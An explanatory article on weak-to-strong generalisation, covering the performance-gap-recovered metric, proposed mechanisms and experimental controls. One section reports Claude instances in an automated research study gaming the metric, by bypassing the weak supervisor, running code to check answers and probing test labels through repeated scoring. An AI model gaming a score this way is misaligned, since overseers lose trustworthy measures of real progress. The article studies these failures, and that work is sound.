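# Why weak-to-strong generalisation occurs, and how to test the explanations

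## What weak-to-strong generalisation is and what has to be explained

In machine learning, a capable model trained on labels from a less capable model often becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. This effect is called weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI named it and designed its standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were thinking of a future in which people may have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. Since nobody could study that case directly, they had a small model supervise a large one and measured what the large one learned.

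In such an experiment, the less capable model is called the weak supervisor, or teacher, and the more capable model is called the strong student. The weak labels are the supervisor's predictions on examples outside its own training data, and they are the only labels for the task that the student is trained on.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning, probes and regularisation

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Pretraining uses no labels for any particular task, but the model still develops internal features, which are patterns of activation that vary with properties of the text such as topic or tone. Later training can use these features.

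Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset for a specific task. For yes/no tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with a small classifier and continued training from the pretrained weights. Fine-tuning may teach a model something new, or it may only bring out an ability the model already gained in pretraining, which researchers call elicitation.

A linear probe is an alternative that takes less compute. The experimenter freezes the model, records its internal activations for each example and fits a linear classifier (a weighted sum with a cut-off) to them. The classifier does very little computation, so its accuracy indicates how directly the frozen model represents the answer. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning. The answer was largely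 present in the activations, but not entirely in a form that a linear classifier could extract.

Regularisation is anything that makes training favour some solutions over others that would fit the labels more closely. The standard example is an explicit penalty on large weights. Regularisation can also be implicit, since stopping training early or having little data can have a similar effect without a penalty.

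### The three-model procedure

Burns and colleagues compared three models on each task. For the language tasks they split the training data in half and proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the true labels of the first half. This was the weak supervisor, and its predictions on the second half became the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those weak labels. This was the strong student.
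3. They fine-tuned the larger model on true labels as well. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do on the task with good supervision.

They scored all three models against true labels on a separate test set. The performance gap recovered (PGR) then expresses the student's gain as a share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

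A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%. In a side experiment on image recognition, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that labelled 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. The student was a linear probe on DINO ViT-B/8, a vision model pretrained without labels. The probe reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9%, the ceiling, when trained on true labels. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%.

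A less accurate student can have a higher PGR. Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller DINO model, which reached only 60.7% under AlexNet's supervision. Its PGR was higher than the larger model's, at 57.8%, because its ceiling was just 63.7%. When the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling is this small, slight errors in any of the three scores can change the PGR considerably.

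### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family for their main experiments. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The PGR was positive for nearly every combination of supervisor and student, but its size depended heavily on the task.

The most favourable results came from 22 language datasets, on subjects such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment. The researchers turned each one into a balanced yes/no task, so that guessing scores 50%. Even with very weak supervisors, much larger students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and for the largest students the PGR was often above 50%. The PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

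The results were different for chess puzzles, where the models had to give the best first move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew.

Results were weakest in reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Developers use reward models to train assistants, so this setting is the closest of the three to practical use.

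These figures come from plain fine-tuning of models that are now several generations old. Burns and colleagues could raise some of them by changing the training loss or the stopping point. The basic effect also appears in other models. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two openly available model families, Pythia and OLMo, with supervisors of about one billion parameters and students of about seven billion. On data about helpful and harmless answers, the students outperformed their supervisors if they had been pretrained for long enough.

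### Why the student should have copied its supervisor

None of this should happen if training fully minimises the student's loss, which measures disagreement with the weak labels. If the student can represent the supervisor's behaviour exactly, has unlimited weakly labelled examples, and trains until the loss can fall no further, it will become a perfect copy of the supervisor. It will then give the same answer as the supervisor on every test item, including the mistakes, so its PGR will be zero. Burns and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves.

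The argument holds even when the supervisor's mistakes look irregular. A trained model with fixed weights that always outputs its most likely answer makes the same mistake each time it gets the same input. With unlimited data, the mistakes are therefore part of the function that the student has to reproduce.

In one experiment that came close to this limiting case, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's label into every prompt, so the student could copy it just by reading the prompt. The gain almost disappeared, with an average PGR under plain fine-tuning of 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks.

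In the ordinary experiments, at least one of the three conditions must therefore have failed. Data and training were limited, because the students made only one to five passes over a finite dataset. Students still agreed with their supervisors on a larger share of test items than the supervisors got right, so they must have reproduced some of the supervisors' errors. Larger students reproduced fewer of these errors than smaller ones did, although a larger model has more capacity to fit them.

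An explanation has to show why the student doesn't simply copy its supervisor, and why it disagrees mostly on questions the supervisor gets wrong. Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly. If the student disagrees on 100 questions chosen at random, it will spoil about 70 right answers and correct about 30 wrong ones, leaving it with about 660 correct answers, fewer than its supervisor. To reach 750 with the same number of disagreements, it would have to correct 75 wrong answers and spoil only 25 right ones, so three quarters of its disagreements would have to fall on the 30% of questions the supervisor gets wrong.

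### The candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed a number of mechanisms, most of them worked out in simplified mathematical models:

- Random errors average out: if the student can find no pattern in the supervisor's mistakes, fitting many examples teaches it the regular part of the labels and little else.
- The student cannot fit the errors: *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) treats the trained student as the closest match to the supervisor among the functions that the student can express, and under certain conditions that match lies nearer to the truth than the supervisor does.
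- Regularisation or short training filters the errors: the student picks up the broad pattern first, and, as Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, showed for a small image-style network with plentiful data, training for too long can undo the benefit.
- Neighbouring examples correct the errors: a wrongly labelled example often has similar examples with right labels around it, and a student that treats similar inputs alike will override the wrong label.
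- The two models represent different things: mistakes that follow from the supervisor's features may have no simple equivalent in the student's features, so that only part of them carries over.
- Pretraining already supplied the concept: the weak labels need only point to something the student already represents, a process that Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed in a two-layer network.
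- The student learns a direction of improvement: Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, took the difference between a better and a worse weak model and trained the student to move the same way from its own, higher starting point.

Unlike the other accounts, the direction account concerns a training signal that comes from comparing two weak models. In Burns and colleagues' procedure, the student sees only one supervisor's labels. Success with paired models shows that weak models can provide useful guidance, but it does not by itself explain why training on one supervisor's labels works.

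Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. Pretraining may both give the student a clear representation of the true concept and leave it without the features it would need to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Three of the explanations would then be correct for the same student. A proof that a mechanism can produce a gain also does not show how much it contributes in a real language model. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) proved in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a linear student can beat a teacher of exactly the same kind, with no pretraining, early stopping or explicit penalty, as long as the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. Yao and colleagues accept that gains without pretraining are possible in such settings, but they regard pretraining as the central mechanism in large language models.

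### What depends on the answer

Which mechanism dominates matters most for what happens as students become stronger. If pretraining supplies the concept, better pretrained students should gain more, up to a limit set by the quality of the weak labels. Yao and colleagues observed roughly this pattern, with no gain early in pretraining, then a rise and then a plateau.

If the gain depends on the student's difficulty in fitting the supervisor's errors, a stronger student could gain less when the supervisor is human. In the 2023 language experiments, larger students copied fewer mistakes, but they had no particular training in predicting what small models get wrong. Models pretrained on human writing have had a lot of practice at predicting people. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) that future models may imitate human errors more easily than the 2023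 students imitated their supervisors' errors.

Where limited data or regularisation does the filtering, the student's size may be secondary. Zeinalpour and Najafi found two regimes when they gave the student more features than the teacher. In one, the student has to exceed a certain width before it gains anything. In the other, the gain depends on the number of weak labels and disappears if there are too many. The teacher's training also matters. According to *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), if the teacher is optimally tuned, the student's error cannot fall faster with more data than the teacher's does.

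The mathematical results also differ in what they mean by a stronger student. Zeinalpour and Najafi measure strength by the number of features. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) points out that Oh and colleagues distinguish the two models by activation function, with a linear teacher and a nonlinear student. Yao and colleagues distinguish them by the amount of pretraining. A theorem about wider students therefore does not automatically apply to students with more pretraining, although a larger commercial language model usually has both. The measured trends cannot settle the matter without an explanation either, because in the same set of experiments larger students had a higher PGR on language tasks and a lower one on chess.

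## Measuring the gain and ruling out trivial causes

Before comparing explanations, an experimenter has to confirm that there is a gain to explain. A student can outscore its supervisor because test questions leaked into the training data, because one training run was lucky, or because the student was already better before it saw any weak labels. Careful handling of the data deals with leaks and luck, but ruling out the third cause requires extra comparison models.

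### Running the measurement

The three-model procedure of 2023 remains in use, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows the same steps. When EleutherAI, a research group that works on openly available models, repeated the experiment, it divided its data into four parts. A careful measurement uses them in this order:

1. Train the supervisor on the first part and the student on the supervisor's labels for the second, as before.
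2. Let the supervisor label the third part too, and use it to choose the student's checkpoint (the saved state of the model at some point in training).
3. Train the ceiling model on the second part with true labels, for as many passes as the student and with as much tuning.
4. Score all three models on the fourth part against true labels, and keep every individual answer.
5. Repeat everything with several random seeds, which change the order of the examples and any random starting weights.

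Information can leak between the supervisor's training data and the data it labels even when the two are kept separate. Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into several yes/no items, one for each candidate answer. If one of these items is in the supervisor's training data and another is in the data it labels, the supervisor has already been trained on part of the answer. To prevent this, they kept all items with the same question or premise in the same half of the data.

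Using true labels to choose the checkpoint inflates the measured gain. A student's true accuracy often rises early in training, then falls as the student begins to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the peak requires true labels, so it would be impossible with weak labels alone. On the 2023 language tasks, stopping at the peak gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than using held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. Some of that advantage may be luck, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

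The ceiling model needs every advantage that the student gets. In one reward-modelling experiment, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. This improved the student, but it also improved models trained on true labels, so the researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra training. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20%. If the ceiling model had not had the extra training, part of the general improvement would have counted as recovered gap.

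### Which answers change

PGR is a single number that doesn't show which answers changed, but two other rates do. The retention rate is the student's accuracy on the questions the supervisor got right, and the correction rate is the student's accuracy on the questions the supervisor got wrong.

Suppose the test has N items and the supervisor's accuracy is a. The supervisor gets aN items right and (1 − a)N wrong. With retention rate r and correction rate c, the student gets r × aN items right from the supervisor's successes and c × (1 − a)N from its failures. Adding these and dividing by N gives:

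student accuracy = supervisor accuracy × retention rate + supervisor error × correction rate

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student keeps 94% of the right answers and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. The student's accuracy is 0.70 × 0.94 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.748, or 74.8%. Compared with the supervisor, it loses 4.2 points by changing right answers to wrong ones and gains 9 by correcting wrong ones.

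Very different students can reach the same score. The three invented students below each have a supervisor that scores 70%, a ceiling of 82% and a PGR of 40%. Agreement is the share of all test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer.

| Student | Retention | Correction | Accuracy | Agreement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 30% | 74.8% | 86.8% | 40% |
| B | 100% | 16% | 74.8% | 95.2% | 40% |
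| C | 85% | 51% | 74.8% | 74.2% | 40% |

Student B gives nearly the same answers as its supervisor but corrects a few mistakes. Student C disagrees with its supervisor on a quarter of the items and gets many wrong that its supervisor got right. An explanation that fits one student may not fit the other, and we cannot tell the two students apart by their PGR.

On yes/no tasks, the two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement equals a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − c). This makes it possible to work out the rates from papers that report only accuracy and agreement:

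retention rate = (student accuracy + agreement − supervisor error) / (2 × supervisor accuracy)

For student A, this gives (0.748 + 0.868 − 0.300) / 1.4 = 0.94, which is correct. The accuracy formula then gives the correction rate.

It also follows that agreement drops below the student's accuracy exactly when the correction rate exceeds 50%. Burns and colleagues saw agreement drop below accuracy in a handful of settings after they added a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the weak label. In the settings that were yes/no tasks, the students must have corrected more than half of their supervisors' mistakes. When they split agreement by whether the supervisor was right, Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss had mainly reduced how often students copied mistakes.

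Random disagreement also corrects some mistakes, so a correction rate needs a random baseline. A student that flipped 6% of its supervisor's answers at random would retain as many of the correct ones as student A does, but it would correct only 6% of the mistakes, a fifth of student A's rate.

The correction rate a student needs to break even also depends on the supervisor's accuracy. At 94% retention, a student with a 70% accurate supervisor breaks even by correcting 14% of the supervisor's mistakes. With a 90% accurate supervisor, the student loses 5.4 points at the same retention and has only 10% of the items to correct, so it has to correct 54% of them to break even. Comparing correction rates between supervisors of different accuracy can therefore be misleading.

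### When PGR becomes unstable

PGR is divided by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so when that gap is small, small errors in the scores change PGR a lot. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student 72% and the ceiling 74% (again invented numbers). The PGR is 50%, but if the student's score moves by one point, it becomes 25% or 75%. With a ceiling of 90%, a one-point change would move PGR by only five points.

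Errors in the other two scores matter as well. If all three scores have independent errors of about the same size, σ, then for small errors:

uncertainty of PGR ≈ σ / (ceiling − supervisor) × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²)

With 1,000 test questions and accuracies near 72%, σ is about 1.4 percentage points. At a PGR of 50%, the uncertainty in PGR is about 43 percentage points for a four-point gap and about 9 for a twenty-point gap. These figures are usually somewhat too high, because all three models answer the same questions and part of the error cancels. An experimenter can allow for this by resampling the test questions many times and recalculating PGR from all three models each time. Resampling does not capture differences between training runs, so several seeds are also necessary.

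Published results show the same magnification of uncertainty. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 for a student trained on one weak model's labels, with a ceiling of 0.898. The student's PGR was 0.421 ± 0.042, so the uncertainty in PGR was almost five times the uncertainty in accuracy, even though the gap between the weak model and the ceiling was large, at 21 points.

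The choice of test questions can change the gap between the weak model and the ceiling. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compared a 500-problem mathematics test with a version ten times as large. The weak model scored 11.4% on the small test and 9.34% on the large one, while the ceiling was 19.6% and 20.12%, so the gap grew from 8.2 to 10.8 points. A hypothetical student scoring 15% on both tests would have a PGR of 44% on the small test and 53% on the large one. The paper concludes that the small test is reliable enough for its purposes, which may be true for large effects.

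PGR is meaningless when the supervisor outscores the ceiling, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats such cases as invalid. With a supervisor at 74%, a ceiling at 73% and a student at 72%, the formula would give 200%, even though the student is worse than its supervisor. When the ceiling is higher, a few datasets with tiny gaps between supervisor and ceiling can still dominate the mean PGR. The median is safer, but readers also need the supervisor, student and ceiling scores.

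### Baselines for trivial causes

The easiest baseline to run is the student before any fine-tuning. PGR compares the trained student with its supervisor, so it includes whatever the student could already do. An experimenter can measure this prior ability with a zero-shot prompt, which contains only the question and instructions, or a few-shot prompt, which adds some worked examples. For a fair comparison, those examples need weak labels too. Burns and colleagues tested prompts with five weakly labelled examples on seven language tasks. The prompts worked poorly for smaller students, but for the largest ones they did about as well as plain fine-tuning on weak labels, or better. Most of the largest students' gain on those tasks was apparently available without changing their weights.

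A student can score low zero-shot on a task it is able to do. On reasoning problems, *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that zero-shot results were significantly lower than results from prompts that included examples supplied by the weak model. An experimenter who optimises the fine-tuning but not the baseline prompt will therefore overstate what training added.

Another baseline trains the student on labels from a model of its own size. If the student outperforms this supervisor by as much as it outperforms a smaller one, the gain does not depend on the difference in capability. However, a larger supervisor is normally more accurate, so the student has fewer mistakes to correct. A proposed remedy is to train the large supervisor on fewer true labels until its accuracy matches the small one's, and then compare retention and correction rates. This matches the number of errors but not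 their structure, because the two supervisors will still make different mistakes.

The experimenter can also train a fresh copy of the supervisor's small pretrained model on the weak labels that the student received. If the copy beats the supervisor, the cause can't be a stronger model, but it might be the new examples or the averaging of random errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi proved that a student can beat a teacher of the same kind, which is a good reason to measure this gain instead of assuming it is zero. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the copy 71.5% and the strong student 74.8%. Then about 3.3 points of the student's 4.8-point gain still need an explanation that involves the larger model.

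Another comparison tests whether weak supervision is useful, more than why it works. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) trains the strong model directly on the limited set of true labels and divides its error by the error of the weakly supervised student. If the ratio is below 1, direct training gives the better model and takes less computation. A student can have a high PGR and still do worse than the directly trained model, because a strong model may need only a few true labels to do well.

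### A replication with open models

EleutherAI tested whether the 2023 result held for models that anyone can download. Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, supervised Llama 3 8B, with eight billion. The group used 25 language datasets, including the 22 from the original study, and used weak labels to choose the student's checkpoint. On four datasets, the supervisor, the student and the strong model trained on correct labels were all almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

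The group scored its models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC does not depend on the model's cut-off between yes and no. A better cut-off alone can raise a student's accuracy above its supervisor's, but not its AUC, so the replication also rules out that trivial cause.

Attempts to increase the effect mostly failed. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the large model learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. This setup is closely related to the baseline in which a student is taught by a model of its own size. The second student had a better teacher than the first but usually performed little better.

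The confidence loss did slightly better. It beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two statistical tests of the difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, neither of them strong evidence. If the two losses were equally likely to win on each dataset, 16 or more wins would occur about 1.3% of the time. Since both tests also weigh the size of the differences, the confidence loss probably did much worse on some of the five datasets where it lost. Two other changes to the loss, one of which trained only on examples where the student was unsure, were no more convincing.

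EleutherAI also fitted simple classifiers to the large model's activations. It used them to predict the answers directly, to replace the weak labels, and to discard the 10% of training examples where the classifier and the weak label disagreed most. All three methods generally did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training, although some did better on individual datasets.

The group suggested that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the large model knows about these tasks. That would explain the failures, but in many cases the student still scored below the ceiling. The suggestion can explain this gap only if true labels taught the ceiling model something new, rather than eliciting more of what it already knew. The failed methods may also have been poor, or the models too small. In the 2023 experiments, too, the confidence loss helped mainly when the student was far larger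 than its supervisor.

### What happens when researchers optimise PGR

Once PGR becomes a target, it can rise for reasons unrelated to the student's learning. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an intensive attempt to raise it. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, the supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

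Results varied more on other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. Anthropic also tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no statistically significant improvement.

The company's two accounts of that last trial differ. The announcement calls the method the most effective one. The technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. The method estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong and combined that estimate with the large model's own preferences. On the production data, these preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the half-point gain was within the noise.

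Some of the Claude instances found ways to score well without any weak-to-strong generalisation. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. On coding tasks, the instances could run the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues warn that test questions from a different source did not expose all the shortcuts, because some patterns in the mathematics and coding data also held in those questions.

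The instances could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time, so they could discover an item's true label by changing that one answer and checking whether the score rose. They could also train with many random seeds and build on the model that happened to score highest. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring had in effect turned their test set into a validation set.

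Reporting the best of many measured results tends to overstate the gain, even if nobody cheats. If 150 methods all had a true PGR of 0.20, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best measured result would be about 0.31 on average. Noise of this size cannot explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily produce the modest differences used to test mechanisms. An experimenter who tries twenty variants and reports the best has the same problem to a lesser degree. Burns and colleagues, who checked their methods against true labels many times, guarded against this bias by keeping their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of development.

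Even when scores are high, someone must still judge what was measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, cites the Anthropic study as an example of AI agents optimising an alignment metric. In the paper's account, humans at this stage of automation still judge whether the underlying property has improved along with the metric.

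A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used stricter controls. The researchers had AI agents develop training methods against faults such as deception and flattery, with several benchmarks for each fault. They chose among the leading methods using one further benchmark that the agents never saw, then tested the chosen method in simulated conversations that had not been used in the selection. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

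## Changing the errors in the weak labels

Once an experimenter has measured a gain and ruled out the trivial causes, the easiest thing to change is the weak labels. The experimenter changes which labels are wrong, but keeps the models, the examples and the number of wrong labels the same. If the student's accuracy changes, the error structure must matter, because the error rate is the same.

### Why random errors average out

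Suppose every label on a yes/no task has a 30% chance of being wrong, whatever the question. The weak label for any question is then correct 70% of the time, so the best prediction of the weak label is the true answer. A student that predicts the weak labels as well as possible will get every question right, even though 30% of its training labels were wrong. Its loss will stay high, because it can do no better than give the true answer a probability of 70%, but its accuracy depends only on which answer it gives the higher probability.

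The student can still learn the right answers if the error rate varies between questions, as long as it stays below 50% for every kind of question the student can distinguish. Where it is above 50%, the best prediction of the weak label is the wrong answer, and more data makes the student more confident in that answer.

A trained supervisor's errors are fixed, so they are not random like coin flips. For averaging to work, they only have to be unpredictable from the features the student uses.

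Majority voting improves accuracy less when the labels' errors coincide. If five labels are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five are wrong on the same questions, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. If all five are wrong together on 15% of the questions and their other errors are independent, the majority is right about 81% of the time, and adding more such labels cannot raise this above 85%.

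The student usually sees only one label per question, so it pools labels across questions. If it represents 1,000 questions the same way and they share an answer, about 70% of their labels will be correct, give or take 1.4 percentage points, so the majority label is almost certainly correct. Pooling fails if the student has enough capacity and training time to memorise individual labels.

### Errors the student can copy and errors it cannot

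Burns and colleagues tested the two extremes with linear probes on SciQ, a dataset of science exam questions. They recorded the activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and trained a series of probes, each on only the first k features. A probe with more features can reproduce any probe with fewer by giving the extra features a weight of zero. A student with more features than its supervisor could therefore copy every one of the supervisor's errors. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples with true labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the students. The researchers compared three kinds of label:

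- **Fully imitable errors.** The labels came straight from a probe with fewer features. Students improved little on their supervisors, and agreed with them on far more questions than the supervisors got right, so they had copied many errors. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because of the limited data and a light penalty on large weights.
- **Random errors.** The researchers flipped true labels at random until the labels were exactly as accurate as those of the weak probes. Students became much more accurate than their labels.
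- **A mixture.** The researchers took the labels of a probe with 300 features and flipped some of them at random. A student with all the features recovered roughly the accuracy of the 300-feature probe.

In the mixture, averaging removed the random flips but not the probe's own mistakes. This agrees with the condition for a gain derived in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), which is that the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors.

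The mixture can also mislead an experimenter about the size of the gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 300-feature probe is 75% accurate. Flipping 20% of its labels lowers their accuracy to 65%. If the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 85%, the PGR is 50% measured from the labels but zero measured from the probe. The same problem arises when an experimenter samples labels from the supervisor's probabilities instead of taking its most likely answer, because sampling adds random errors that the student can easily remove. Experimenters can avoid this by separately reporting the accuracy of the labels and of the supervisor's most likely answers.

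The SciQ test used one dataset and one model's activations, and its student had all the supervisor's features by design. If the supervisor were a real small model, a larger student might not share all its features.

### Six ways to place the same number of errors

In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues compared labels from an ordinary weak supervisor with five artificial sets. They made each artificial set by flipping just enough true labels to match the supervisor's error rate.

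| Label set | Which labels are wrong | What would predict an error |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those the small model gets wrong | Whatever misleads the small model |
| Random | A random selection | Nothing |
| Longest prompt | The longest examples, in characters | Length |
| Shortest prompt | The shortest examples | Length |
| Ceiling model unsure | Those on which the strong model trained on true labels is least confident | The strong model's own doubt |
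| Ceiling model sure | Those on which that model is most confidently correct | The strong model's own confidence |

PGR varied widely between the sets of labels, although all had the same accuracy. The researchers also tracked how often the student agreed with the labels during training. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, students learned the errors much faster than those of a real weak supervisor. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training, because they never learned to predict which labels were wrong.

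The errors of a real weak model therefore seem to lie somewhere between random flips and a simple rule. The student can learn them, but it learns the task first. Stopping training before it learns the errors would help, but there is less time to do so when the errors follow a simpler pattern.

The ordinary weak labels in the 2023 study were probabilities, while a flipped true label is either yes or no. Unless the experimenter converts both to the same form, the comparison changes the information about confidence as well as the error structure. The choice between a probe and fine-tuning can also affect the result. To reproduce the longest-prompt errors, a student has to give the true answer to short prompts and the opposite answer to long ones. A linear probe can't do this by adding a weight for length, which would push all long prompts towards the same answer. It needs a feature that already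 combines length with the answer. A probe may therefore appear to resist errors that a fine-tuned model would quickly learn.

Changing the errors also changes which questions have wrong labels, and some questions are harder than others. Burns and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids this problem by writing the weak label into every prompt, so the labels stay the same and only copying becomes easier. Even with the confidence loss, the average PGR was then only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. However, the label was also in the test prompts, so the student could copy it there without having learned anything about the supervisor.

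Random errors can be more harmful than other kinds. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on data in which between 0% and 80% of the labels were wrong. They created the errors either by flipping labels at random or by keeping the labels and replacing the pictures with wrongly labelled ones from web searches. On a dataset of car models, networks trained from scratch averaged 53.8% accuracy with random flips and 77.7% with web errors. On a more general image dataset, the figures were 58.3% and 64.9% for networks trained from scratch, while the two kinds of error did about equal harm to pretrained networks.

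These were the best scores during training. By the end, accuracy had fallen much further with random flips, because the networks memorised the wrong labels. The web errors may also have been milder because many of the mislabelled pictures showed things outside the set of classes, and learning to mislabel such pictures does not lower a network's score on a test that contains none. This reason does not apply to weak supervisors, whose errors are on the same kinds of question as the test.

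### Learning from labels close to random guessing

In the SciQ test, students that could copy their supervisors mostly did. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that, in a theoretical model, a student that can represent its supervisor exactly can still become almost perfect, even when the supervisor is barely better than guessing.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

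- The features follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the true answer depends only on whether one of them is positive or negative.
- There are far more features than training examples. A small group of features, including the one that determines the answer, varies much more than the rest.
- The supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, and the important group stands out less among them.
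- Both models fit their training labels exactly, choosing the smallest possible weights that do so.
- The number of weak labels lies within a certain range.

The supervisor learns from a few true labels. It puts a little weight on the right feature and spreads the rest over many irrelevant ones, so its answers are close to random but slightly correlated with the truth. The student then fits a larger number of the supervisor's labels. The right feature varies more in the student's representation, so a small weight on it explains a lot of the labels, and a preference for small weights favours it. The irrelevant part of the labels is spread over so many features that it has little effect on any new example.

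Wu and Sahai call the amount of true signal in the student's output the survival and the amount of everything else the contamination. The student's accuracy depends only on their ratio:

student accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan(survival / contamination)

A ratio of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 53%, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. With too few weak labels, the ratio tends to zero as the problem grows, so the student's accuracy also falls to chance. Above a threshold number of weak labels, the ratio grows without limit.

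The model's scale is far from that of ordinary experiments. One example that satisfies the theorem, invented here for illustration, has 1,000 true labels, about 30 million supervisor features and a billion student features, which puts the threshold on the order of 8,000 weak labels. The theorem describes only how these quantities grow together, so it doesn't guarantee success at any particular size. In Wu and Sahai's simulations with 50 true labels, the supervisor's accuracy stayed close to chance, and the student improved gradually as weak labels were added, rather than in a sudden jump.

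Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its supervisor once there are many more weak labels than features. This probably explains why the SciQ result looks so different. The SciQ students had 13,000 labels, and a mid-sized language model usually has only a few thousand features at each layer. The student and supervisor also used the same activations, so the truth stood out no more in the student's representation than in the supervisor's. A student that can represent its supervisor therefore won't necessarily copy it. Copying also depends on how easily training finds the copy, which depends on the amount of data and on which features are prominent.

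The supervisor's errors follow a fixed rule that the student could express, so the result does not come from averaging independent flips. It does rely on a similar cancellation, with the errors spread across many features instead of many labels. The two models must have different features, because with the same features the improvement from guessing to near-perfect accuracy is impossible in this setting.

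### Equally accurate supervisors, different students

If the student copies some errors and loses others, a supervisor's accuracy is a poor measure of how well it teaches. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked this out for students that are linear and minimise squared error. In the simplest case, the student ends up as the closest match to its labels among the functions it can express. Any supervisor's error then splits into a part the student can express, which it inherits in full, and a part it cannot express, which it filters out:

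supervisor error = inherited error + filtered error

student error = unavoidable error + inherited error

The unavoidable error is the error that remains even when the student is trained on true labels, because the student cannot express the target perfectly. The student outperforms its supervisor when the filtered error is larger than the unavoidable error.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, the unavoidable error is 2 and two supervisors have squared errors of 8 and 2, an average of 5. If the student can express the small error but not the large one, the less accurate supervisor produces a student with an error of 2, the best possible, and the more accurate supervisor produces one with an error of 4. The students' average error is 3, which is lower than the supervisors' average. If the student can express the large error but not the small one, the students' errors are 10 and 2, an average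 of 6, which is higher than the supervisors' average even though the supervisors are as accurate as before.

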